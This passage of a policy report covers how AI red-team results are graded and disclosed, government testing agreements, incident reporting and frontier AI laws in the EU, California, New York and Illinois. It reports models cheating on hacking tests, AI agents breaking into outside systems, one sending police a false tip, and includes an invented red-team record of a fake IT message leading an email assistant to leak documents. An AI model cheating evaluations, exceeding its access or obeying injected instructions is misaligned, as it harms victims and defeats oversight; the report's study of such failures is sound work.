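*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct the count using a sample graded by people, which shows how often the software is right about harmful and harmless answers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the software catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It will flag about 59 answers, so the company will report a rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. An analyst can use the two error rates to correct the reported figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*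 (2026) adds that the software may make different mistakes on different models, so a report that compares models should state whether it used the same sample to correct all of them.

Someone also has to review what the model did during a test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules or took shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on hacking tasks. In one of its own tests, NIST found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer to a hacking challenge online. A grader that only checked the final answer would have counted the challenge as solved.

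A grading rule can also take account of what the user asked for. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, has graders rate the user's request before they see the reply, because a harmless reply makes a dangerous request look innocent and a dangerous reply makes an innocent request look dangerous. The same working scanner counts as a medium problem if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. In September 2026, six models' violation rates on Scale's 1,849 prompts ranged from under 1% to 44%. Readers would learn little from comparing another company's 5% rate with these figures unless they knew that company's prompts and grading rule.

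### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies report the results of testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose two models both help with 2% of requests about weapons when their safeguards are on. With the safeguards off, one gives expert advice and the other repeats textbook errors. If the companies reported only the 2%, readers couldn't tell that a jailbreak or a theft of the weights would be far more serious for the first model.

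Bowen and colleagues draw different conclusions from each combination of results:

| | Refuses reliably with safeguards on | Often complies with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even with downloadable weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before the next, more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found without safeguards | May be safe as a controlled online service, if the company protects the weights | Unsafe to release until the company strengthens the safeguards |

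The top row depends on how hard the testers tried. Bowen and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of bringing out everything a model can do, so "no dangerous ability found" has the same weaknesses as any other clean result.

A version described as having no safeguards also has to lack them in practice. Meta described some of its 2024 cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests, so the tests may have understated their ability. A company can address this by reporting how often the supposedly unrestricted version refused. It may have to train an unrestricted version specially, which costs money and creates another dangerous set of weights to protect. This is worth doing when the potential harms are severe, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a good result came from a harmless model or from safeguards that someone may soon defeat. Bowen and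 colleagues would send the detailed results to approved government bodies and allow companies to publish less.

### The minimum record

Companies usually have the facts needed to interpret a red-team result but often don't report them. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that only 2 of 21 governance frameworks require reports to disclose the resources and access that evaluators had. Kaur reviewed nine public reports from AI developers and found only one harm rate given with exact numbers of both failures and attempts.

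Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave four failures on 328 prompts. But Anthropic had generated five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't tell how often a user would get a harmful answer.

Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields, several of them statistics that most red teams can't yet estimate. The nine fields below are enough for an outsider to do the main calculations. The company and its results are invented.

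| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Email assistant 4.2, frozen on November 2, 2026. Customers will get 4.2.1, which differs only by the fixes below. |
| Safeguards | Round A: no training against hidden instructions, filter off. Round B: both on, as for customers. |
| Access | Testers saw the assistant's replies and action log, but not its weights or the filter's rules. |
| Hours | Four testers, 120 hours in all: 40 on round A, 60 on round B, 20 on the retest. |
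| Attempts | 600 in each round: 40 attack ideas with 15 wordings each, every wording tried once. |
| Grading rule | An attack succeeds if any part of a private document reaches an outside address. A program checks the log, and two people checked 100 of its decisions. The team fixed the rule on October 30. |
| Failures | Round A: 180 of 600. Round B: 6 of 600, all from one idea, a fake message from the IT department. |
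| Fixes | Engineers retrained the filter. The assistant now asks the user before sending a document to a new address. |
| Retest | The six successful wordings, 50 times each: 96 of 300 worked on version 4.2 and none of 300 on 4.2.1. Then 600 attempts on 4.2.1 using 40 new ideas with 15 wordings each: none worked. |

A regulator can see from this record that the safeguards cut the success rate from 30% to 1%. But the 1% is misleading, because all six successes came from one idea, a fake IT message. On the unrepaired version, the successful wordings worked about a third of the time, so a scammer who thought of that idea would probably have needed no more than five emails.

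The final 600 attempts all failed, which would put the plausible success rate below 0.5% if they were independent, but they came from only 40 ideas, each worded 15 ways. If all the wordings of an idea always succeeded or failed together, the team would effectively have run 40 trials, and the upper limit would be about 7.5%. The company therefore can't claim that fewer than one attack in 200 will work, but it can report that it found one way to make the assistant leak documents, fixed it, and found no other in 20 more hours of testing.

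## Sharing findings with governments by agreement

A developer can show its red-team results to officials without publishing them, and it can let officials attack the model themselves. Government testers may know things about nerve agents or military hacking that few company employees are cleared to know, so they can recognise a dangerous answer that the company's own team would judge safe. In the United States and Britain, this testing is done under agreements that no law requires a company to sign.

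NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, intended to help all of them learn, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. A company may be comfortable with sharing but nervous about reporting, because a report puts a particular failure on record under its name.

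### What a developer hands over

CAISI announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part.

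According to NIST's announcement, carried by EIN Presswire, CAISI tests models before release and can assess them again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can compare a model's answers with secret information.

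In return, the company learns what the testers found. NIST's announcement describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary, so the company decides whether to fix a weakness. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described her company's agreement as joint work to test models, assess safeguards and reduce large-scale risks. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with Britain's AISI, which also gets models before release.

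The public used to see some of CAISSI's results. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had it take down its announcement of the new agreements. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that publication had still not resumed. CAISSI still publishes guidance, such as the October practices on incidents, which it helped write, but not its findings about named models. A hospital choosing between two models therefore can't tell whether either did badly in CAISSI's assessments.

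| Arrangement | What the company provides | Who examines it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | CAISSI, with experts from other agencies | Published assessments until June 2026, none since |
| White House framework of August 2026 | Models that reach a classified level of hacking ability | National security agencies, led by the NSA | The executive order, but not the framework |
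| AISI's agreements | Models before release | AISI | Some results, and accounts of AISI's own July incident |
| Voluntary incident reports | Details of control incidents and near-misses | CAISSI and the NSA | Whatever the company publishes |

### A framework with secret tests

Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2 order on voluntary testing, was behind the halt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security officials develop a classified method of measuring how well a model can hack. A model that reaches their threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access to it for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners". Trusted partners are firms, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a powerful model early. A power company might use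 that time to find holes in its network before criminals can use the model.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework by its early August deadline. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

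There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A developer could train its next model on a published task, which would inflate the model's score. Publishing a task built on a software flaw known only to the NSA would reveal the flaw. Semafor's columnist adds that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, including tools for attack and defence that it would want to keep private anyway.

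Critics reply that regulators don't approve medicines by secret methods. The Associated Press makes a similar comparison with the US road safety agency, which shares its crash-test data. The analogy fails for the test tasks themselves, because crash-test results don't help anyone attack a car, but it is much stronger for the rest of the framework. The White House could reveal who runs the tests, how long they take, how a developer can dispute a result and how many models have crossed the threshold, because this information wouldn't teach anyone to hack.

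Semafor's columnist also thinks people needn't fear a cover-up, because the science is too young for the government to have much to hide. But if the framework contains little, there is little reason to keep it secret, and secrecy makes the tests easier to oversell. A developer could tell customers that the government had examined its model, and they couldn't know whether this meant a month of expert attacks or a short benchmark.

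The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

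This would help with technical errors but do less for public trust, since the centres depend on government contracts and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The federation's other proposal, that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, is easier to defend. Early access to a powerful hacking tool is valuable, and without published criteria a rejected company can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked political connections.

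### Britain's access to American models

The US government may object even when AISI has an agreement with an American developer. In September 2026, news reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter published that month, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

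In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology can't take such arrangements for granted.

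The American government has a reasonable case for looking first at a model that might break into its networks, and AISI's containment failure in July strengthened that case. But excluding AISI for long would waste a capable tester. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. If AISI sees a model only after release, it can still warn people about a weakness, but too late for the developer to fix it before customers use the model.

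### Telling victims, officials and the public

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices in October. The last three cover what a company should disclose after an AI agent breaks its limits.

National Law Review explains that under Practice 8, the company should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target. If an agent broke into a small firm's server only to reach a bank, the company should tell the small firm too. The company should also give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with others in the chain, such as the contractor that built the test.

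Under Practice 9, the company should first make any reports the law requires, including to CISA and law enforcement, and then volunteer information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. The agencies want the voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised computers would not show how to prevent a repeat.

Practice 10, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, asks companies to share details with the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. That phrase sets no fixed deadline, so a company can delay for a long time. By comparison, a Senate bill would require big AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report a security incident to the government within 72 hours.

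Disclosure was much slower in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent entered Services Australia's Medicare portal, according to the security executive in TechRadar. He points out that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. A victim with that policy would have had six days left to save its earliest logs after an 84-day wait. After four months, the time Google took to confirm Gemini's breaches, those logs would already have been deleted. The Medicare breach happened before the agencies published their practices, so it can't show whether companies follow them.

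These figures also combine the time a company takes to notice an incident with the time it then takes to tell anyone. On July 18, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the tip went undetected for 72 days. A rule about prompt notification wouldn't have helped, because the failure was in monitoring. It isn't possible to tell from the 84 days alone how long OpenAI knew before it told Australia. Companies should therefore report the date of the incident, the date they discovered it and the date they told the victim.

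A company has some reason to wait, because early facts are often wrong and a mistaken warning wastes other people's time. But before it finishes investigating, it can send a system's owner a short first notice that its agent may have entered the system between certain dates and that the owner should preserve the logs. The transcripts and explanation can follow.

### What makes companies hold back

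Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts classified material and confidential business information, but officials decide what qualifies, and a requester can challenge their decisions in court. A company that sends CAISI a description of a working jailbreak can't be certain that a judge won't order its release years later.

Companies also worry that volunteered information will become evidence against them. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, acts against firms that deceive consumers, and its lawyers would find it useful to compare a developer's incident report with its advertising. The National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and the agencies' definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for documents in lawsuits. It notes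 that the practices do not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate.

That is sensible advice for the company, but it works against practice 9. Officials most want to know why the agent misbehaved, which is what a lawyer has most reason to withhold. A company that follows both the agencies and its lawyers may send a report that describes the event accurately but is vague about the cause. For example, the company might report that the agent reached an outside server but omit that three engineers had warned about the open connection in May, because that admission could lose it a lawsuit.

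Leaks are harder to assess. The Hindustan Times and the Associated Press both relied on unnamed people for their accounts of CAISSI's troubles. Those people described struggles over control but did not reveal test results. But if officials talk to reporters about each other, a developer can't assume that none will ever talk about its models.

A developer may also fear that a government will use its disclosures against it in an unrelated dispute. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. At the time, Anthropic had a testing agreement with another part of the US government. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", Tom's Hardware reported. Nothing in that account suggests that test results played a part, but a company in such a dispute would think carefully before volunteering a list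 of its model's failures.

Another worry, analysts told the Hindustan Times, is that national security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. Even so, OpenAI has argued for preserving CAISSI's power and has asked policymakers to increase CAISSI's funding. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't object to government testing in principle, and may prefer testing by technical staff at a civilian agency to the alternatives. OpenAI also has an interest in being tested by an evaluator that can't punish it.

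### Who CAISSI answers to

These fears depend partly on who sees CAISSI's findings. On October 12 The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises that report. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISSI. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

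On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps money.

White House advisers can act faster on a warning they hear directly. CAISI, however, badly needs support. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up shares in the company to take the job. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

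But the informal reporting line is a problem even if everyone involved is honest, because nobody outside can check whether a political adviser asked for softer wording. A formal line would allow a written rule on who sees a draft and who may change it. CAISSI's halt on publication makes the problem worse, because there is no published assessment to compare with what its scientists found. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

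One remedy would be for CAISSI to send its signed technical findings to the developer and the president's advisers at the same time. The White House could still read everything, and the advisers could disagree in a separate memo, but they couldn't quietly rewrite the findings because the developer would have a copy.

### Limits on how officials may use a report

Cybersecurity law already addresses some of these fears through a principle known as limited use. Officials may use a volunteered report to understand an incident and help people recover, but not to punish the organisation that sent it.

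In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 exempts reports made to CISA from public-records requests and preserves any legal privilege. With some exceptions, regulators can't base enforcement on information they obtained solely through such a report. The protections also cover voluntary reports of cyber incidents. Since 2024, Australia has had similar limits on what its Signals Directorate can do with information that organisations volunteer. Neither country gives companies immunity, so a regulator that learns the same facts from a witness or its own investigation can still act on them. It should be able to, because otherwise companies could keep evidence from being used against them by reporting it first.

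These laws are poorly suited to AI control incidents. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to help victims of cyberattacks, but when a developer's agent breaks into a government portal, the victim is the government. The American protections apply to reports made to CISA, but under practice 9, developers send the voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA. Some control incidents, such as the false tip to Philadelphia police, aren't cyber incidents.

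Aviation offers a closer precedent, because the people who report are often the ones who made the mistake. Pilots can report errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes are not covered. Removing names would work less well in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had filed a report.

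The ten-day deadline and the exception for accidents would carry over. The case for full protection is strong for a near-miss, because it has harmed nobody outside the company and officials might never hear of it otherwise. Where an agent has harmed an outsider, Congress could protect only the company's explanation of the cause and keep the facts of the damage available to regulators and courts. It could also withdraw protection for the explanation if the company was slow to tell the victim. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a legal reason to contact Australia sooner.

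CAISI can't create these protections by agreement, because a contract can't override the Freedom of Information Act or bind another agency's investigators. Congress would have to act, and Congress had not given CAISI permanent legal standing when Tom's Hardware reported on the agreements in May. NIST plans to examine information-sharing and reporting needs for AI, according to MeriTalk, but NIST can't change the law either.

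Limits on how the findings are used would also do little about leaks or political pressure. The best precaution against leaks is to hand over less. A developer can let government testers work on its own secured systems, keep a record of who opened each result, and describe how a jailbreak works without supplying the exact text. CAISSI would still learn how serious the weakness was, and a leaked copy of its report would be much less useful to an attacker.

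## What the law requires developers to report and publish

Agreements with CAISI or AISI are voluntary, but laws in the European Union and California already require developers of the most capable models to report on their risks. A similar law in New York takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which none of the other three laws do. Only the EU law directly requires developers to attack their own models. All four laws let developers edit what the public sees.

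### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) places special duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its physical equipment against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The model's technical documentation must describe any internal or external red-teaming, and the AI Office can demand to see that documentation. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish the test results.

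The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025) describes in more detail how companies can meet the AI Act's safety and security requirements. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

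Signatories write a framework explaining how they manage systemic risks, then a report on each model with its evaluation results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They give both to the AI Office, and they can't remove anything from the model report unless a national security law requires it. They also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception made sense in 2025, when there were few such evaluators, but it rewards a company for searching half-heartedly.

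Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The company decides whether a summary is needed and what to cut. The AI Office doesn't approve the summary in advance, but it holds the full report, so its staff can notice if the company has left out something important.

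Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The definitions three American states share

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to these large developers.

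The laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself.

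The thresholds leave out some developers whose models could be dangerous. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a framework that covers, among other things, the capabilities they treat as dangerous, their safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using their own models internally.

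The New York and Illinois laws never mention red-teaming. A developer must explain in a framework how it assesses its models and then follow that framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a company promises in its framework to do six weeks of adversarial testing by biologists before each release, stopping after two weeks is a violation. But a company that promises only "appropriate testing" can hardly violate its framework, which gives lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer each year. New York's law limits this slightly by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. In both states, large developers must also publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing the framework, so a company that shortened its testing from six weeks to two would have to explain why in public.

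### California

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. The law firm ZwillGen explains that large developers must review their frameworks every year and report their assessments of internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

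SB 53 doesn't require an audit. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, and they don't require one either.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set out how auditors can apply to become "independent verification organizations", a status that recognises their expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Each organization must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes that affect its independence. It won't have to report what it found at any particular company.

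The law does not require developers to hire a third-party auditor, but it gives them a mild incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A careful company might therefore pay for an audit, but one that expects a bad result might prefer not to, since the person suing would want to know what the auditor found.

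The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A developer could still choose not to have its compliance with SB 53 audited, but if it wanted an audit, it would have to use a registered firm.

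AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence than most voluntary arrangements. An auditor can't check a system that it helped to build. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who had a material role in the audited work as an employee of the audited company during the previous 12 months. Nobody working on the audit can negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

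The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must include the results, suggested remedies, and any limitations, such as systems the auditor couldn't examine. The law doesn't require the company to publish the report or send it to the state. The public will be able to look up an auditor's qualifications and standard procedures, with trade secrets removed, but not its findings.

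### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Negotiators replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

New York's amended law, set out in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, much less time than California allows. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Developers also send it summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees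 to a different schedule.

These reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption addresses one of the fears that make companies reluctant to tell CAISI about failures. But New York doesn't promise to limit how it uses the reports, and the office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who can seek penalties. Starting in 2028, the office will also publish an annual account of incidents, with the companies' names removed and the figures combined.

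New York's most unusual provision lets this office write rules, including new requirements to report or publish information that would help safety and transparency. For example, the office could require companies to state how many attacks they tried in each area of risk, without the legislature passing another law. These rules may affect how much New Yorkers learn about red-team results more than the Act itself does.

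### Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits, so large developers will face this requirement only in Illinois. It takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

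The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to publish a high-level summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report.

The company sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency the same redacted copy that the public sees. If officials ask for access to the report, the company must grant it "with redactions". The Act doesn't give officials a right to ask for an unredacted copy. It does exempt any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes have one, perhaps because a company volunteered it or a court ordered it.

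The published copy could still be informative. The auditor has to cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement
- how well the company's internal controls work, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the methods of the audit and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
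- the people involved, their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor managed those conflicts

The lead auditor signs the report. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Accountants have had such standards for decades, but nobody has yet written the equivalent for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as enough evidence.

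The audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model or try to steal its weights. For example, if a company's framework requires a yearly review of access to unreleased weights, the auditor checks whether the review took place. If it did, the company has complied, even if 400 people still have access afterwards. A good auditor might still criticise this in the section on internal controls, so readers can judge the value of these audits by how detailed that section is.

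A company must give its auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published documents. But it can require them to read the material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are understandable when a file describes how to reach the weights of a model worth billions, but they also make it harder for the auditor to prove later that a conclusion was justified. A company could protect its secrets and still allow notes by keeping them in a locked room on its site.

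The Act sets a deadline for publishing the report but not for finishing the audit. A company that hires an auditor in early 2028 might not publish anything until late that year or afterwards.

### The four laws compared

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
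| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Testing or audit | Adversarial testing; under the code, usually outside evaluators too | Whatever the company's own framework promises | As in California | As in California, plus an annual independent audit |
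| What the authority gets | Serious incident reports; under the code, the full framework and model reports | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risks | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risks | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| What the public gets | Under the code, summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, and a transparency report for each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a summary of the audit and the redacted report |
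| Grounds for withholding | Protecting safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | As in California | As in California |
| Who can check what was withheld | The AI Office, which has the full text | No outsider routinely; the attorney general can sue | No outsider routinely; the attorney general can sue | The auditor, for most documents; the attorney general can sue |
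| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The American penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold for counting as large would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in New York. The state laws will work mainly through embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits by others who read what the companies publish, so their effect depends heavily on the content of those publications.

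### Incidents the state laws miss

Illinois and New York define a "critical safety incident" in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

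Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report it until someone was hurt, which might be a year later. The EU's code, by contrast, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights, within five days.

Developers probably wouldn't have to report most of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents under these definitions either. Nobody has reported that the break-ins killed or injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face only if its agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls, and this showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Developers could spend weeks disputing whether an incident met those two conditions.

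A narrow definition keeps a small state office from receiving thousands of reports about minor faults, and it means companies know that a report is serious. But the theft of weights is rare and easy to define, so requiring companies to report it would add very little work. None of the three states requires companies to report near-misses, though the federal agencies ask them to do so voluntarily in their October practices.

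Britain may go further with amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Kanishka Narayan announced on October 12, 2026. They would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" and make sure serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that many details of the plans were still being worked out. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold, told the magazine that their success would depend on which organisations had to report, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident.

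The amendments impose no duty on British developers until they become law. Narayan's announcement concerned incidents, and he didn't propose that companies publish audits or red-team results. The term "near miss" will cause difficulty because cautious companies will read it more broadly than others. British drafters could at least start from the US agencies' definition.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

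Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state laws by passing a federal one. In 2025 the White House tried twice to get Congress to override most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such provision from a budget bill, and House Republican leaders then left another out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

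Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation that December. PYMNTS' *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later. Trump's order can't repeal a state statute, so developers must still comply with the state laws unless Congress overrides or a court blocks them.

MLex (2026) reported on September 10 that federal AI legislation remained stalled, even though Newsom and major AI companies were calling for national standards. Newsom had just approved SB 813 and AB 1405. A developer can meet most current state requirements with the same documents, because the states copied so much from one another. The main additional requirements are the Illinois audit and New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Even so, a company may well prefer one federal law to several state laws, particularly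 if the federal law is weaker.

New York and Illinois can both accept compliance with federal rules in place of their own. New York's new office can decide that a federal incident-reporting standard is good enough, and companies can then follow that standard instead, as long as they send New York copies of their reports. Illinois lets a company satisfy the whole Act by following an approved federal law, regulation or guidance document, which must require independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those in Illinois. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA can't qualify because they are voluntary and so don't require anyone to have an audit.

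In both states, a company that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance can become binding in this way too.

### Who decides what to withhold

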